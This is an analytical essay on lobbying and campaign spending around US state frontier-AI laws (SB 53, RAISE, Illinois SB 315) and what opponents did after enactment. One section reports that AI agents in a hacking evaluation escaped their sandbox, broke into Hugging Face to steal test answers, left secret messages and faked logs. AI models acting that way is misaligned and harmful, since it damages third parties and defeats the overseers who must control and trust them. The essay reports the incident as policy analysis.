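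Day then praised Newsom for vetoing AB 1064, a bill on AI companions, which are chatbots used for company or emotional support. She thought the bill's aims were good but its language was too broad. A group can dislike a badly drafted bill and still support efforts to protect people from harmful uses of AI, which Day said everyone should welcome. But of the state bills her article names, the only one closer to the use of AI than to its development is AB 1064, which she opposed.

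### Critics who helped shape the alternative

Several prominent researchers opposed SB 1047, including Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2024). Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill nearly two months after she came out against it, and then chose her to help lead his working group. Her role shows that someone could reject SB 1047 and still recommend public disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but it does not amount to support for SB 53, because the group endorsed no bill.

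The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, quoted the group's report to justify the main parts of the bill. The chamber of commerce and its allies quoted the report in their letter to argue that the bill failed to meet its standard. By doing so they accepted, at least for the purposes of the letter, that California could legislate on frontier AI.

The University of California supported SB 53, although researchers at seven of its campuses had signed a letter against SB 1047. The researchers were not speaking for the university, which had its own reason to support SB 53 because the bill provides for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research. The bill requires the state to place CalCompute within the university if possible.

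### Why the opposition weakened

Lower cost best explains why the chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association dropped their outright opposition. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, while SB 53 caps the penalty for any one violation at $1 million. The terms the three associations asked for would mostly have made compliance easier. But lower cost does not explain why they wanted the bill to include small developers, or why five groups remained fully opposed.

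Newsom's position must have mattered too. In 2024 opponents had good reason to hope for a veto, and Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, publicly predicted one. SB 53 came a year later and followed a report that Newsom had commissioned, so a campaign for a veto was much less likely to succeed. A company's lobbyist might therefore have saved money and goodwill by staying quiet, whatever the company thought of the bill.

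The timing helps somewhat to separate these two explanations. The working group published its report in June 2025. OpenAI and the Consumer Technology Association both wrote to Newsom in August, when the bill still required audits, so his evident interest in legislation had not silenced them. OpenAI's warmer response came after legislators had narrowed the bill, which suggests that the changes mattered. But it also came after Newsom had signed the bill, so his decision alone could have changed OpenAI's tone.

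Some of the effort may also have moved to Washington. The investors wanted Congress to act, and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the proposed moratorium on state AI laws earlier that year. But the wider technology industry was still lobbying in Sacramento. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a "lobbying blitz" there in the same months over AB 1064 and a rival bill, SB 243. Since companies and associations were still willing to fight state bills that worried them, their quieter response to SB 53 more likely means that it worried them less, or that they had other bills to deal with first.

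The move to Washington explains Andreessen Horowitz's relative quiet on SB 53 better than the narrowing of the bill does. The firm never faced compliance costs, so cutting audits and penalties could not save it any, and its stated objection remained after the cuts. Of the groups that fought SB 1047, the investors were the loudest in 2024 and among the quietest while SB 53 was before the legislature, but the cuts seem to have changed their minds the least.

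## New York: the lobbying against RAISE and the campaign against its author

Andreessen Horowitz said little about SB 53 while California's legislature was debating it. In New York, a coalition that the firm backs ran a public campaign against RAISE, and a super PAC that it helps fund later spent about $8 million to keep the bill's author out of Congress. The super PAC spent most of that money after December 2025, when Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsors agreed to cut RAISE back to roughly California's terms. That agreement sharply reduced the bill's burden on developers within a few days, so comparing each opponent's actions before and after it is a fairly clean test of whether the cost of compliance drove the opposition.

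### Objections before the bill passed

When the lobbying began, RAISE required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. On 12 May 2025, eight organizations wrote to legislative leaders in a letter published as R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The organizations, which included the technology trade associations Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that audits would slow every new model and hurt startups most. They also said that holding a developer liable for misuse was like holding a carmaker responsible for every accident.

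They also called the bill premature and said its supporters had not shown that it would make AI safer, an objection that goes well beyond audits. For example, they argued that exempting Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities, amounted to admitting that the rules were unnecessary. This argument was weak because the exemption could just as easily have been a mistake, which lawmakers could fix by removing it.

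On 29 May, about 30 venture investors, most based in New York, wrote a more limited letter, which appears in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They warned that developers would have to wait for audits because there were few qualified AI auditors. They also feared that liability would deter individuals and small teams from releasing open models. They asked legislators to reconsider the auditing and liability provisions and offered to help.

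The legislature passed the bill two weeks later without the audits. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores had consulted large laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said he dropped the audits because the industry refused to accept them. This fits his account that some AI companies responded to his drafts in detail while venture firms in California declined to suggest edits. The New York investors fit his description of venture firms less well. They raised their concerns late, but they named the two provisions that troubled them and did not object to publishing safety plans, as one would expect of opponents worried about cost.

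### The American Innovators Network's campaign

AIN, the coalition that Andreessen Horowitz backs, began its campaign in June with a memo to legislators. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reports that the memo attacked RAISE and two other bills, one on disclosing training data and one requiring developers to make AI ethical and transparent. AIN said it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" and asked legislators to revise the bills. It also listed worst-case scenarios in which teachers, people who support victims of domestic violence, and students would face rules meant for companies like OpenAI. These scenarios were far-fetched as a warning about RAISE, given the bill's $100 million threshold.

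Kristen Gonzalez, the state senator who sponsored the third bill, told City & State that she had not yet seen an AI bill that the industry was truly willing to support. At the time, her complaint supported the view that companies reject any regulation, but it became outdated in December.

AIN signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms to work in Albany and across the state during 2025, according to disclosure records that Transformer examined. One firm, J Strategies, offered "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting local people to speak up, circulating petitions and organizing on social media. AIN also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Nearly $60,000 of this bought Google advertisements about RAISE, which appeared more than six million times between late June and early October. Some of its Facebook advertisements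 linked to a form letter addressed to the governor.

The advertising was mostly about jobs. The American Innovators Network (AIN) warned on X that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs in New York, and claimed on its campaign page that "hundreds of thousands" of jobs were at risk. The AI Alliance, which also opposed the bill, counted about 400,000 high-tech jobs statewide, so the larger claim implies that a bill covering a handful of developers threatened a large share of them. AIN gave no calculation for either number.

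### Requests for a veto

After the bill passed on 12 June, opponents turned to Hochul, who could sign it, veto it or ask for changes. NetChoice requested a veto on 17 June in its *New York Senate Bill S6953B Veto Request* (2025), arguing that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, blame developers for what criminals do, and punish them under standards too vague to follow. It also argued that making companies describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm would violate the First Amendment. CCIA (2025) requested a veto the same day, objecting mainly to liability for other people's actions. The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked a clear rationale, a concrete benefit to the public and "any demonstrated urgency", according to Transformer. Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology trade group, said that RAISE and other bills would "squander" New York's position in AI.

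These objections did not all depend on the same parts of the bill. The table shows which of them still applied after December.

| Objection | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audits are costly and auditors are scarce | No audits | No audits |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Yes, within limits | No such duty |
| "Unreasonable risk" is too vague | Applies | The standard is gone |
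| Startups could face the full set of duties | Possible for heavy spenders without revenue | Not below $500 million in annual revenue |
| States will impose conflicting rules | Applies | Mostly answered by the match with California |
| Describing risks is compelled speech | Applies | Still applies |
| Nobody has shown that the law is needed | Applies | Still applies |

CCIA lobbied on both states' bills in the same year. In New York, it wanted a veto of a bill with a limit on release and penalties of up to $30 million. In California, three months later, it opposed SB 53 only "unless amended" and asked for changes to deadlines and redactions. The difference suggests that CCIA did not reject every state law on frontier AI. BSA and the Chamber of Progress opposed both bills outright.

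### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it, and sign it on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year. On 9 December 2025, Governor Hochul sent RAISE back with its whole text crossed out. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that the replacement was the text of SB 53 with minimal changes, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* also describes it as nearly verbatim.

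Hochul's text dropped the ban on release and the test based on computing costs, and it cut penalties to $1 million. The American Prospect reports that the deadline for reporting incidents grew from 72 hours to 15 days unless someone was at imminent risk of death. Lapowsky adds that RAISE as passed had required a report once a developer had "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm, while Hochul's text generally required one only after harm had occurred.

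Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been urging Hochul to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, defended the idea, saying it would "help create a de facto national standard", according to Fox News. But Hochul's text went further than Tech:NYC had asked. Lapowsky's sources said the group had told legislators it preferred some of RAISE's language to California's, and Hochul kept none of it. Lobbying therefore doesn't fully explain what she did. She may have found it easier to defend a text that another Democratic governor had already signed, or she may have wanted to open negotiations with an extreme offer.

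The super PAC Leading the Future launched an advertisement against Bores that same week, more than six months before New York's congressional primary. Bores took it as "a message to the governor" that she might be the next target, and one of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared her. Neither had direct evidence. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions. Bores had also raised money for Hochul, bringing in $250,000 for her campaign at a recent fundraiser. The timing makes some attempt at pressure plausible, but Hochul could have preferred the lighter text without any pressure.

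Lapowsky also points out that copying California's law was largely redundant, because SB 53 already bound the same developers. The main addition was that New York's attorney general could punish them too. One source saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. If that is right, opponents who cared only about the cost of compliance had won nearly everything they wanted before the negotiations began.

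Bores and Gounardes recovered part of what they had lost. The final deal restored the 72-hour deadline. It also requires developers to report an incident when they reasonably believe one has occurred, whereas Hochul's text required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Developers must describe their safety measures "in detail" and say how they will "handle" risks, while California's law requires them to say how they will "approach" risks. The sponsors also won the new oversight office and the higher penalty for repeat violations. The law gives wider access to incident reports as well, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

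Bores and Gounardes did not recover the ban on release or the test based on computing costs. Bores told City & State that the result proved SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety", which he said some in the industry had been claiming it was. Gounardes called RAISE the strongest law in the country. The law is much weaker than the bill they passed in June but still a little stricter than California's, so both can be right.

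### Reactions at the signing

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for RAISE, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic's support was unsurprising because it had already backed SB 53. OpenAI's support is better evidence that the cuts mattered, because the company had opposed SB 1047 but by December had welcomed disclosure laws in two states.

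Tech:NYC (2025) also changed its mind. Six months after saying that the bill would squander the state's lead, it called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The group had negotiated over the wording, and it stopped objecting when most of the burden was gone. This is about the closest match in New York to the behavior expected if cost drove the opposition, although Tech:NYC also had to keep working with a governor who had just helped its members.

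The American Innovators Network (AIN) changed its position less. In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, its executive director, Vanessa Day, thanked Hochul for amendments that recognized "the unique needs of Little Tech" and said the coalition shared the law's aim of transparency. But she remained concerned about "a growing patchwork of state-by-state AI regulations for small developers to navigate". She had said much the same when Newsom signed SB 53, and both statements promised constructive dialogue.

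By this point the complaint about small developers had little to do with the law, which gives them light duties at most. Day might answer that other states could still write different rules, but then her objection should weaken as more states copy California.

AIN's tone was milder than in its summer campaign, and its remaining objection was about which government should write the rules. Day said New York's proper role was to enforce laws against harmful uses of AI. Andreessen Horowitz takes the same position.

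### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It has one arm for each political party.

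Its founders copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had advised Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reports that the industry spent over $130 million through super PACs in the 2024 elections and helped to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the approach as raising a very large sum, punishing candidates who favor unwelcome rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Under this approach, one visible defeat can influence many politicians whose races the super PAC never spends money on.

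Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic, whose support for state AI laws had alarmed opponents of those laws. Without that support, he told Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily". If Kovacevich is right, the group's founders were reacting to a series of state laws, of which New York's was only one.

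Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, named Bores as the group's first target on 17 November 2025. They accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). RAISE still had its ban on release then, so the announcement is no help in choosing between the three readings. About three weeks later, the group raised its pledge from "millions" to at least $10 million, according to Bores's *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026). That would put the increase at about the time Hochul was finishing her rewrite.

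### The Manhattan primary

Bores was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers midtown Manhattan and the Upper East and Upper West Sides. It is a safe seat for Democrats, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose its next representative.

The December advertisement attacked RAISE directly. According to Lapowsky, it described the bill as "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", and Axios reports that the advertising also said the bill would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs". The patchwork charge was outdated within days, when the two sides agreed on a text based on California's.

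As the primary approached, Leading the Future said less about the bill and more about Anthropic. Vlasto accused the company, its investors and the groups it funds of spending millions to send Bores to Congress. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, Leading the Future had opposed the original bill but "acceded" to the version that Hochul signed. The group still called Bores's views extreme.

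By 19 February 2026 the super PAC had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Stan puts the final figure at more than $8.1 million. About $7 million, or 86%, therefore came at least two months after Hochul signed RAISE on the promise that legislators would cut it back. By comparison, AIN's whole New York campaign cost at least $300,000. The opponents with no compliance costs of their own spent far more after the bill was weakened than before.

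Bores's supporters spent even more. Most of their money came through Public First, a network of political groups that wants stronger AI safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. It made its first reported outlay in the race, $450,000, in February. Estimates of the total vary with the groups counted:

- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's own spending at roughly $13 million, while Stan puts it at about $15 million.
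- City & State (2026) cites a count by Politico of about $18 million, which includes a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic.
- Rogelberg gives $19 million for all the super PACs that favor AI safety.

In a statement to The New Republic for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, Leading the Future claimed that these groups had started the spending war. But Leading the Future had named Bores as a target three months before Public First entered the race, and had already spent more than twice Public First's opening $450,000. The claim is fairer for the last months of the campaign, when Bores's allies outspent his attackers by about two to one.

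Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second with about 35%. The result gave Leading the Future little beyond the defeat of its target, because Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE, campaigned on AI safety and backed a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his own side would "win either way".

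The attacks probably did not decide the result. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Lasher, who used to work for him, which was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who held the seat, also endorsed Lasher. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the AI safety group that co-sponsored SB 53, argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. He told Axios that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin is on Bores's side of the dispute, and a candidate's support usually grows as voters learn his name. But the attacks did bring Bores national attention and at least $13 million in help, which a state legislator would not normally get.

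### What the money was meant to achieve

Hochul had signed RAISE six months before the primary, so defeating Bores could not change it. The spending is evidence of how the donors wanted to influence later laws, but not direct evidence of what they thought of the signed law. The Associated Press report suggests that they could accept it.

The campaign is still hard to explain by compliance costs alone. Rinehart's highest estimate put a large developer's staff time at about $1.1 million in the first year. Leading the Future spent more than seven times as much on one primary, even though California already required nearly all the work that New York requires. A group concerned only with the costs of the law would have had no reason to spend that much. The donors may have been trying to prevent more expensive laws, which is reasonable for an investor. If so, their concern was future regulation,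 and making RAISE less burdensome would not have satisfied them.

Leading the Future may have spent part of the money simply to keep a promise. It had publicly pledged at least $10 million while RAISE still contained its ban on release, and if it had withdrawn when Hochul rewrote the bill, other politicians might have decided that its threats were empty. It ended up spending somewhat less than it had pledged. This explanation weakens the inference from the later spending, but it assumes that the group cared a good deal about whether its threats were believed.

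Bores and his campaign said the aim was deterrence. He wrote that the super PAC's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for his campaign, told The New Republic that the founders wanted every member of Congress to see regulation as "complete political destruction". Bores and Cass had an obvious interest in saying so, but Kovacevich, whose association had asked Hochul to veto RAISE, also told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He described Leading the Future's signal as a warning not to push for regulation without the industry's input.

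That last part describes Bores's case unfairly. He had shown his drafts to the leading companies and removed the audits they disliked. By his account, the venture firms that funded the campaign against him had chosen not to comment.

Deterrence also explains the choice of race better than a wish for friendlier votes in Congress does. The seat was safely Democratic and Bores's main rival was a co-sponsor of RAISE, so beating Bores was unlikely to produce a representative who opposed AI regulation. If the goal was to gain votes, it would have made more sense to spend the money on a close race between candidates who disagreed about AI.

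The donors may instead have wanted to stop Bores in particular. He has a degree in computer science, had already passed one AI law, and planned to write rules in Congress on AI development, chatbots and data centers. He would probably have been a more effective opponent than Lasher, even if the two voted the same way. That motive is sensible, but it fits poorly with the claim that the only problem is states writing the rules. Bores told Transformer that the best version of RAISE would be a federal one, and he was running for Congress, where Leading the Future says such rules belong. The group could reply that Bores would have voted against overriding state laws, but Lasher might well do so too.

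A spokesperson for Leading the Future told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and called for a "transparent, national AI framework". A framework fitting that description could impose strong federal duties or almost none.

Leading the Future did not run another campaign like the one against Bores. Sledge calculates that it and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42%, on Bores alone. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and its candidate lost the competitive race where it spent the most, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. It finished with just over $20 million left. Other politicians could see Bores's race as a warning against regulating AI, because he attracted $8 million in attacks and lost, or as encouragement, because he came close and the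 winner also promised to regulate AI.

### OpenAI and its president

News reports often called Leading the Future "OpenAI-linked" or described the primary as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. The super PAC's main link to OpenAI is Brockman's donations, which are his own money. OpenAI itself supported RAISE when Hochul signed it, in the same weeks that the super PAC was running ads against its author.

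The company went further in July 2026, three weeks after the primary, when its chief global affairs officer published *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the beginnings of a common baseline and encouraged other states to pass laws that mirror one another, which he called "reverse federalism". He also listed independent audits among the essential elements, although Bores says the industry refused to accept audits in RAISE the year before.

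A company that holds this view does not object to every state law on frontier AI. But Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and against adding their own provisions, so OpenAI accepts the existing laws partly because it hopes they will stay much as they are. This resembles the argument from precedent, except that OpenAI, unlike AIN, has named the duties it would accept from a state.

Brockman's donations are relevant to OpenAI because he is its president and co-founder, and the company could benefit from a super PAC that frightens legislators while its own staff praise the laws they pass. But attributing the campaign against Bores to OpenAI, as Larsen did when he cited "OpenAI's threats" as his reason for helping Bores, confuses a donor with his employer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

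Anthropic's connection to the other side is more direct, because the company gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. But that doesn't mean all the money spent for Bores was Anthropic's. Carson says his organization had raised $30 million from other sources before that gift, and Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

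## What opponents did once the laws were enacted

A company that still objects to a law after it takes effect can do the minimum required to comply, sue, ask the federal government to override it, or oppose similar bills in other states. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so there has been time for all four responses to appear. The RAISE Act's duties do not begin until 1 January 2027, so compliance with it cannot be judged yet.

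### Compliance with SB 53

The leading laboratories had to write little from scratch. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, the system it uses to classify a model's risks and decide on safeguards. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The first public dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with this rating, to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without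 them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence.

OpenAI may well have meant the framework that way, but it explained this only in the safety report released with the model. SB 53 allowed it to amend the framework beforehand. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not confirm or deny that he was investigating.

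The trade associations had warned in 2025 of million-dollar fines for paperwork errors. This dispute was more serious because it was about whether a company had applied the safeguards it promised. It came to light only because outsiders compared two public documents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this, arguing that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance and makes enforcement depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

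Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His case at the time, over sexual images that xAI's chatbot made of people without their consent, was unrelated to SB 53. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Because compliance costs little and the state does little to check it, a company's quiet compliance is only modest evidence that it accepts the law.

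### The Hugging Face incident

The reporting duty has turned out to be even lighter. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Yet Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

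*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation.

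Arnold and Llerena were also unsure in July whether the models had deceived anyone, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The evaluation group METR later found that agents had left one another secret messages, and Mission Local adds that they faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes deception much easier to show. The state's position now depends mainly on the last condition, and it is at least debatable whether models that hack another company unprompted show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

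Opponents of SB 53 are partly responsible for this gap, because legislators added the requirement of actual harm to some categories to address the opponents' concerns. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law.

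In its August 2025 letter asking Newsom to rely on federal standards, OpenAI had warned about the cost of regulation to startups: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said OpenAI's new proposal could itself build a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

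The proposal would keep few startups out of the market unless legislators also lowered the revenue threshold. It would mostly affect OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would gain if Google and Meta had to adopt them too. Anthropic acknowledged a similar interest when it supported SB 53.

The request suggests that OpenAI did not reject all regulation, or all state rules on developing models. But OpenAI risked little by making it, because the legislative session ended in ten days and it was doubtful that legislators could act in time. The request also came a month after a serious embarrassment for the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the proposal but called OpenAI's claim to have supported the law "a little funny".

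Some of the laboratories that supported state law also sought a lighter federal approach. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that executives of top AI companies met President Trump at the end of September and endorsed a federal policy that favors self-regulation over government oversight.

### The executive order and the courts

The most open resistance to state laws after their enactment has come from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It had three main parts:

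- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds that included interference with interstate commerce.
- **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The order's own example of a bad law was Colorado's.
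- **Funding.** States with such laws could lose some of their money from a federal broadband program, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.

SB 53 is a disclosure law, so it was an obvious candidate for the list. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the threats did not deter the states. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order. Illinois enacted its law the following July "despite strong opposition by the Trump administration", according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission had separately suggested it might use its own powers to override state AI laws. A week after the order, Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing the idea (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

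The best-known company lawsuits are xAI's challenges to Colorado's law and to AB 2013, California's law on training data. There appears to be no similar case against SB 53 or RAISE. SB 53 was still in operation in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment published Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing it.

Opponents have several reasons not to sue. Andreessen Horowitz has no duties under either law, so it would struggle to show a court that they injured it. The laboratories do have duties, but OpenAI and Anthropic support the laws, and a rival that sued would be asking a judge to excuse it from describing its safety practices. Trade associations can sue on their members' behalf, as NetChoice has done against other California technology laws. But lawyers had already warned the American Innovators Network that compliance costs alone would not win a case, and a defeat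 would confirm the states' power. Opponents may also prefer to let the Justice Department bear the expense. The lack of a prominent suit is consistent with the view that opponents objected because of cost, since the laws are cheap to obey, but opponents who hated the laws for other reasons might also decline to bring a weak case.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois provides better evidence, because its law adds a new duty to those that opponents had already seen. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, mostly copies the California and New York laws. It requires published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours. The new duty requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer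 first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators, partly at Anthropic's request, postponed the audits by a year and added rules on who could perform them and how to protect companies' secrets. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to The X Radio.

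Fortune (2026) reports that earlier in the session, in April, OpenAI was backing SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability even when a model caused 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore seems willing to accept audits but keen to avoid liability, which could cost it far more.

Most critics of the Illinois bill concentrated on its audits. Jeremy Kudon, who by then directed the American Innovators Network, told Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, that the audits set the law apart and that "Everything else is defensible". He had expected Illinois to adopt SB 53's terms, which he called a standard "growing in acceptance". In May he had complained to legislators that audits broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework. This was a large change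 for the coalition, which had responded to both SB 53 and RAISE by warning of a patchwork of state laws.

NetChoice also changed its position after arguing in New York that RAISE would add to a patchwork of state laws and violate the First Amendment. In a letter to Illinois Governor Pritzker on 2 June, NetChoice (2026) asked him to veto SB 315 or, if he saw merit in the rest of the bill, to strike only the section on audits. A week earlier it had also complained to a House committee about vague terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but the letter did not repeat that complaint.

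| Group | Duties copied from California and New York | Yearly audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported | Supported, with suggested amendments |
| OpenAI | Supported | Supported |
| American Innovators Network | Called them "defensible" | Opposed |
| NetChoice | Asked for a veto, but offered to settle for removing the audits | Opposed |
| TechNet | Not the focus of its reported testimony | Objected |
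| Chamber of Progress | Opposed the bill | Opposed the bill |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed the bill | Opposed the bill |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No known position of its own | No known position of its own |

Besides backing the American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz is a partner of the Chamber of Progress, along with Google, Apple and Amazon, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Neither connection proves that the firm agreed with what these groups said about SB 315. Kudon's concession is particularly hard to reconcile with the firm's view that states should leave the regulation of model development to Congress, since SB 53's terms are rules on development.

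### Whether audits are workable

NetChoice's best argument was that there is no agreed way to audit the safety of a frontier model. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no professional body has written such standards for this purpose or certifies people to apply them. A company could face a penalty of up to $3 million for failing to get an audit that no one is qualified to perform. TechNet likewise objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

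The objection is fair but overstated. An auditor under SB 315 has to decide only whether the company complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework, and not whether a model is safe. Outside groups already do harder work. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI, although OpenAI limited what they could examine. The law also gives auditors about 18 months to prepare. Still, the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that even a company's own promises can be difficult to interpret. An auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required the missing safeguards. That supports TechNet's point about judgment, but it is also a good reason for someone other than OpenAI to decide.

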